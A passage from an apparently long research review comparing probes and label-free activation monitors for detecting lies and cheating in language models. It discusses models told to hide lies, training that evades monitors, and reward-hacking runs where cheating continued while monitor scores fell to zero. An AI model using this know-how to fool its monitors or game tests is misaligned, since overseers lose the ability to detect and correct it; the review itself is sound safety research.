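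Manson justifies using surface area by arguing that linear methods are likely to fail on this kind of data. But the experiment didn't train a probe, so we can't tell whether one would have done worse.

### Length again

Both scores could reflect the amount of text rather than deception. Nyoma tested this on the smallest Qwen model by padding the honest prompts with a repeated "Note:" to make them as long as the deceptive ones. The lies still scored higher on all 20 geography facts, averaging 0.238 against 0.179.

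The padding makes the two matrices the same size, but it doesn't make the two texts equally varied. A repeated word probably produces similar activations each time, which a few directions can capture, so the padding should raise residual rank less than the instruction to play a story, which consists of ordinary sentences. A stricter control would pad the honest prompt with an equally long instruction that doesn't ask for a lie.

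Another of Nyoma's experiments comes closer to that. The model plays a bluffing game in which it must make the user believe something false, but the prompt doesn't supply the lie. The comparison prompt asks the model to help a teammate. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini on 11, and every lie had a higher residual rank than the true answer to the same question. This is probably the best evidence in *Rift*, because the two prompts are similar in length and both consist of ordinary text. They still differ in content, and a game about fooling someone may be more complicated to process than one about helping, whether or not the model lies.

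The samples are also small. At the usual 95% level, 11 correct answers out of 11 are compatible with a method that is right only 76% of the time, and 24 out of 24 with one that is right 88% of the time. Both calculations assume that the facts are independent, which is generous because one prompt template produced them all.

*Rift* also tests supervised probes, some of which failed after padding. To compare models of different widths, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. Probes trained on one model family then detected lies in another with an average AUROC of 0.933. After padding, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 (a small model based on Llama's design) still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. But the AUROC of a Qwen probe applied to Phi-3-mini fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe almost always scored honest answers as more deceptive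 than lies.

Nyoma found that the filler changes Phi-3-mini's activations unusually strongly, but did not determine whether the probe failed because it had relied on length or because the padding itself disrupted it. Residual rank passed its padding test on the smallest Qwen model, where the probes also kept working. Until residual rank is tested with padding on Phi-3-mini, where it separated lies most cleanly, the comparison doesn't show that this label-free score is more robust than the probes.

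Manson corrected surface area for response length, but the correction may be incomplete. Surface area had a correlation above 0.99 with each of its two components, total step length and total curvature, which ought to behave quite differently. Making every activation ten times larger would multiply the step lengths by ten and divide the curvature by ten. The two would still rise and fall together if both mostly depended on the number of tokens, and explanatory answers tend to be longer than evasive ones. If the correction fully removed the effect of length, something else must explain the correlation.

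### Asked to hide, or trained to hide

*Rift* describes its signature as resistant to concealment. The test adds a line to the bluffing game that tells the model to make its lie sound natural and confident so that the user never suspects anything. The concealed lies still scored above the true answers on all 24 facts for Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 for Phi-3-mini. Their average residual rank was higher than that of ordinary lies, but Nyoma notes that the longer prompt could explain the increase.

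This is useful because a deployed model may well receive such instructions, or give them to itself. But the instruction was about how the answer should sound to a reader and didn't mention the monitor. The model also had no information about its residual rank and no practice at lowering it. Similarly, a person told to lie convincingly would work on their words and tone, and we wouldn't expect their brain scan to change in any particular way.

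A model that is told to hide from a monitor can only use the control it already has over its activations, because following an instruction doesn't change its weights. Under optimization pressure, training penalises the monitor's score, and each step adjusts the weights to lower it, even if the model has no information that a monitor exists. A monitor's success against instructed hiding is therefore almost no evidence that it would withstand this training. The frozen supervised probes in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments might also have looked robust if they had been tested only against an instruction to hide.

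Nyoma makes the same distinction and calls it an important open question whether a model trained to minimise the signature could evade the detector. Nyoma suggests testing this by fine-tuning a model with a penalty on its own residual rank and checking whether it can suppress the signature without losing the knowledge.

The results table on the project page may refer to a first attempt. Under the heading "Necessarily-detectable", Nyoma lists a preliminary result that the signature "resists 150-step LoRA suppression". The entry doesn't give the model, the number of facts or the scores before and after suppression. The result isn't in Nyoma's abstract or in the results table on the page for the released code, and no fuller account appears to be public.

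A run of 150 steps isn't trivially short, since the Zurich and Tübingen team's harmfulness training lasted 50. But the signature could have survived training for other reasons. The penalty may have been too weak to change anything, as the flat curve suggests for Llama-2. The score may also partly reflect the length and variety of the prompt, which stay the same however the model lies. In that case, residual rank would be hard to suppress for reasons that have little to do with deception, and "necessarily detectable" would be the wrong conclusion. To rule out these explanations, the experiment would have to show that the penalty lowered residual rank on at least some inputs, that the model still represented the correct answer but gave a false one, and that residual rank still separated lies from honest answers to prompts of similar length and content.

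No one has tested semantic surface area on a model trained, or even instructed, to hide its signal from a monitor. Some of the simulated thoughts in Manson's prompts are about withholding information from the user, but Manson didn't change either model's weights. Manson still suggests that the shape of a model's processing may be harder to hide than its content, and that geometric monitoring could keep working on models that have learned to evade linear probes. The limitations section acknowledges that a sophisticated system might learn to keep its geometry consistent while it deceives.

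## Comparisons of both kinds under the same pressure

To find out which kind of monitor lasts longer, researchers have to put both under pressure on the same model. At least two studies have tested both kinds. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that optimization can defeat both probes and outlier detectors. Defeating the outlier detectors also tended to defeat probes that read the prompt, but did not reliably defeat those that read the model's own output. *CORVUS* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that adapting a model against fixed hallucination detectors weakened both trained probes and scores that need no training. The tests on backdoored Llama models in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) included no supervised probe, so they can't show which kind lasts longer.

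Both kinds of monitor can fail, so using no labels or measuring distance in every direction at once doesn't guarantee that a monitor is safe. But both studies deliberately searched for ways to make monitors fail, and a monitor that fails under such a search might still keep working longer than another in ordinary training.

### A stricter test may not last longer

The carry-over that Bailey and colleagues found seems to favour outlier detectors. If activations that evade an outlier detector usually evade a probe too, but not the reverse, the outlier detector is the stricter test. That would make sense, since a distance score checks every direction and a probe checks only one. But this can only be a tendency, because in the 4,096-dimensional example harmful activations could evade the distance score while a probe still identified them almost perfectly.

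A stricter monitor doesn't necessarily withstand more training. Suppose a model trains against a distance score for 200 steps, and the distance score fails at step 20 and the probe at step 150. At the end of the run both have failed, which looks like carry-over from one to the other, although the probe lasted more than seven times as long. Researchers would have to measure both monitors throughout the run to see which failed first. They would also need a second run that trains against the probe, because the number of steps it takes to defeat one monitor is a poor guide to the number for the other.

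The carry-over may be more useful for deciding which monitor to keep out of training. Training against an outlier detector may also defeat a probe, so a developer who does this can't count on the probe as an independent check. If the one-way pattern holds for other models, it looks safer to train against a probe and keep the outlier detector for checking.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

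A monitor that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose. In *CORVUS*, three of the four training-free scores had average AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58 before the adaptation, and these changed by less than 0.04. The fourth, which uses attention patterns, started at 0.71 and lost 0.17. This was similar to the two trained probes, which started at 0.67 and 0.73 and lost 0.22 and 0.16. The average losses, 0.06 for the training-free scores and 0.19 for the probes, make the training-free scores look much more robust mainly because they include the three that started near chance.

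A fair comparison therefore needs a behaviour that both monitors detect well at the start. Duan required an AUROC of at least 0.75 before each update, so every result concerned a probe that had initially worked. Both monitors also have to be tested on the same models and tasks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, one distance-based score averaged an AUROC of 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.94 on Mistral 7B, and no detector worked on every model and task.

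Both monitors should also read the same layer and tokens, and pool them in the same way. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much the choice of token can matter. Its probe for cheating on programming problems had an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the end of the model's code. During training, the probe instead read a token after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully. Its score there was about one billionth from the first recorded step, so the model trained almost as if it had no monitor.

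The training budget is hard to match because the same number of steps can apply very different amounts of pressure. Zhou and Tao gave three monitors the same weight in training, but they warn that this doesn't make the pressure equal. The probe's score entered through both gradients and the reward, while the other two scores were rescaled and entered only through the reward. Researchers could instead train at several strengths and compare the monitors at points where the model's output has moved equally far from the original model's.

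The trained models must also still misbehave and be able to do ordinary work. If the bad behaviour has stopped, a low score is correct. If the model has become less capable, the comparison may be measuring that loss. Bailey and colleagues found that evading monitors made a model worse at a complex task. If a model produces broken text, a distance score would probably flag it as abnormal and appear to have detected harm, which could distort the comparison in that score's favour.

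The false-positive rate at which recall is measured can change the ranking even among monitors of one kind. In Duan's experiments, probes for personal information lost a median of 0.089 in AUROC after model updates, compared with 0.014 for probes for high-stakes situations. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probes for high-stakes situations did worse, with median recall falling by 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for personal information. At 5%, median recall fell by 7 points for high-stakes situations and 14 for personal information.

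The results also depend on whether researchers reset the threshold. In *CORVUS*, one training-free score, which measures how widely the activations for an answer spread out, lost only about 0.01 in AUROC under optimization pressure. But with the threshold unchanged, the share of hallucinations it caught fell from 7% to 10%, depending on the model, to zero on all four models.

Finally, if one monitor is refit, the other should be too. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the model stayed harmful when the probe was frozen but mostly didn't when the probe was updated. Comparing a frozen probe with a distance score that uses a new reference set would therefore bias the result against the probe.

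The invented figures below show how changing one condition can reverse the ranking. Suppose a probe starts with an AUROC of 0.98 and a distance score starts with 0.83, and one copy of a model is trained against each. Each row after the first changes one condition from the first row.

| Comparison (invented figures) | Probe | Distance score | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC after 200 steps, both frozen | 0.70 | 0.80 | Distance score |
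| AUROC after 50 steps, both frozen | 0.90 | 0.82 | Probe |
| AUROC after 200 steps, both refitted | 0.95 | 0.81 | Probe |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate after 200 steps, both frozen | 20% | 5% | Probe |

The distance score does better in the first row and the probe does better in the other three, so if a paper reported only one row, its recommendation would depend on which row that was. These figures are invented, and they could just as easily have favored the distance score in three of the four rows.

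### Why a low score needs a separate check of behaviour

Zhou and Tao trained Llama 3.1 8B to write short programs, rewarding it for passing one visible test. The model could cheat by writing the expected answer into its code. They detected this cheating with two hidden tests per problem, which did not affect the reward.

Besides the probe, Zhou and Tao used two monitors that estimate how early in its written reasoning the model settles on its final answer, because a cheating model can settle almost immediately. One monitor checks five points in the reasoning and the other checks a single early point. They trained the model three times against each, changing only the random seed.

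All six runs ended with a median monitor score of zero. The model cheated on 9%, 13% and 16% of its attempts in three runs, and on 88%, 93% and 94% in the other three, not far below the 98% it reached with no monitor. The models in the three runs with more cheating had mostly learned to settle on the answer later, and still cheated. Average scores did not reliably indicate how much a model cheated either. Among the runs with the single-point monitor, the one with by far the most cheating had the lowest average.

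These two monitors don't read activations, and the probe never gave a usable signal, so the experiment can't rank probes against label-free monitors. But the problem applies to any score used in training, since a model can lower it without behaving better. Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs that mostly cheated from the ones that didn't.

Hidden tests can also miss cheating, since a program with enough answers written into it could pass all three without solving the problem. The runs with little cheating might have cheated more if training had continued past step 120, since one of the other runs switched to near-constant cheating only at step 96.

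For some kinds of bad behaviour, nobody has a good hidden test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that learned to judge loan applicants partly by nationality, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of it. The model may have planned to conceal this, or it may just have picked up a habit of describing some applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely but say that finding out would take further investigation. Developers most need monitors for behaviour that is hard to check in other ways, but that also makes it hardest to tell whether a monitor still works. Researchers can compare monitors on tasks with hidden tests, but must then assume that the ranking holds on tasks without them.

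### The cost of refitting

Probes retrained on the changed model often recover most of the accuracy that frozen probes lose, so the choice of monitor may depend on what refitting requires. A probe needs labels that are valid for that model, while a distance score needs a reference set still known to be normal.

Some labels stay valid when the model changes. Instructions for making a bomb are harmful whoever wrote them, so a developer can refit the probe on the old labelled texts, as the Zurich and Tübingen team did throughout training. The new model reads those texts instead of writing them, but *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) suggests that this weakens the probe relatively little. In its experiments, monitors trained without the activations that produced the behaviour kept most of their performance, though monitors trained with them did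 consistently but modestly better.

Labels for deception are less durable because they depend on the model as well as the text. A false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false, and training can change that. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, even for unchanged models. A model in a role-play may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be honest. To refit a deception probe properly, a developer would have to settle these questions again for the new model.

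Duan found a repair that takes fewer resources and needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases where a model update had made a probe unreliable, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. These were ordinary updates, and the method may not work as well after training against the probe. A distance score could in principle use the same map and keep its old reference set, but small errors in the map would probably affect it more than they would affect a probe.

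A distance score needs no examples of bad behaviour, but it does need examples of good behaviour, which can also be scarce. Of the models that Naagarajan and Streif tried on their customer-service tasks, only Llama 3.1 succeeded often enough to provide a reference set. Sampling more runs didn't help.

The examples may also be less clean than they look. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, point out that anomaly detectors usually assume clean training data, while real data often contain unnoticed anomalies. They cite an analysis of 57 datasets in which the median share of anomalies was 5%.

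Even 5% can ruin a Mahalanobis distance. In the 4,096-dimensional example with a harmful shift of 15 standard deviations, the distance has an AUROC of 0.96 with a clean reference set. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a very large reference set is harmful in the same way, the variance along the shift $s$ becomes

$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2 ,$$

which is about 11.7 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, up from 1. The harmful direction now looks like one in which normal activations vary a lot, and the AUROC falls to 0.55. A score that uses only the standard deviation of each coordinate, like Naagarajan and Streif's, would fall only to 0.94 if the shift is spread evenly over the coordinates, because no single coordinate's variance changes much. At 30% contamination it would fall to 0.76. Their real monitor did better than this. With about 30% unlabelled failures in its reference set, its AUROC was 0.849,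 compared with 0.842 without them. Real failures may do less damage because they come in several kinds and don't all pull the reference in the same direction.

Optimization pressure can contaminate a reference set far more heavily. In the Zhou and Tao runs where cheating took over, at most 3.4% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones. If a developer refitted a distance score on apparently successful programs from one of those models, at least 96% of the reference set would be cheating, and honest solutions would score as abnormal. Keeping the old reference set would avoid this but leave the score exposed to drift. The developer could clean the new set by running the hidden tests on every program, but the results would also be labels, and with enough honest examples the developer could use them to train a probe.
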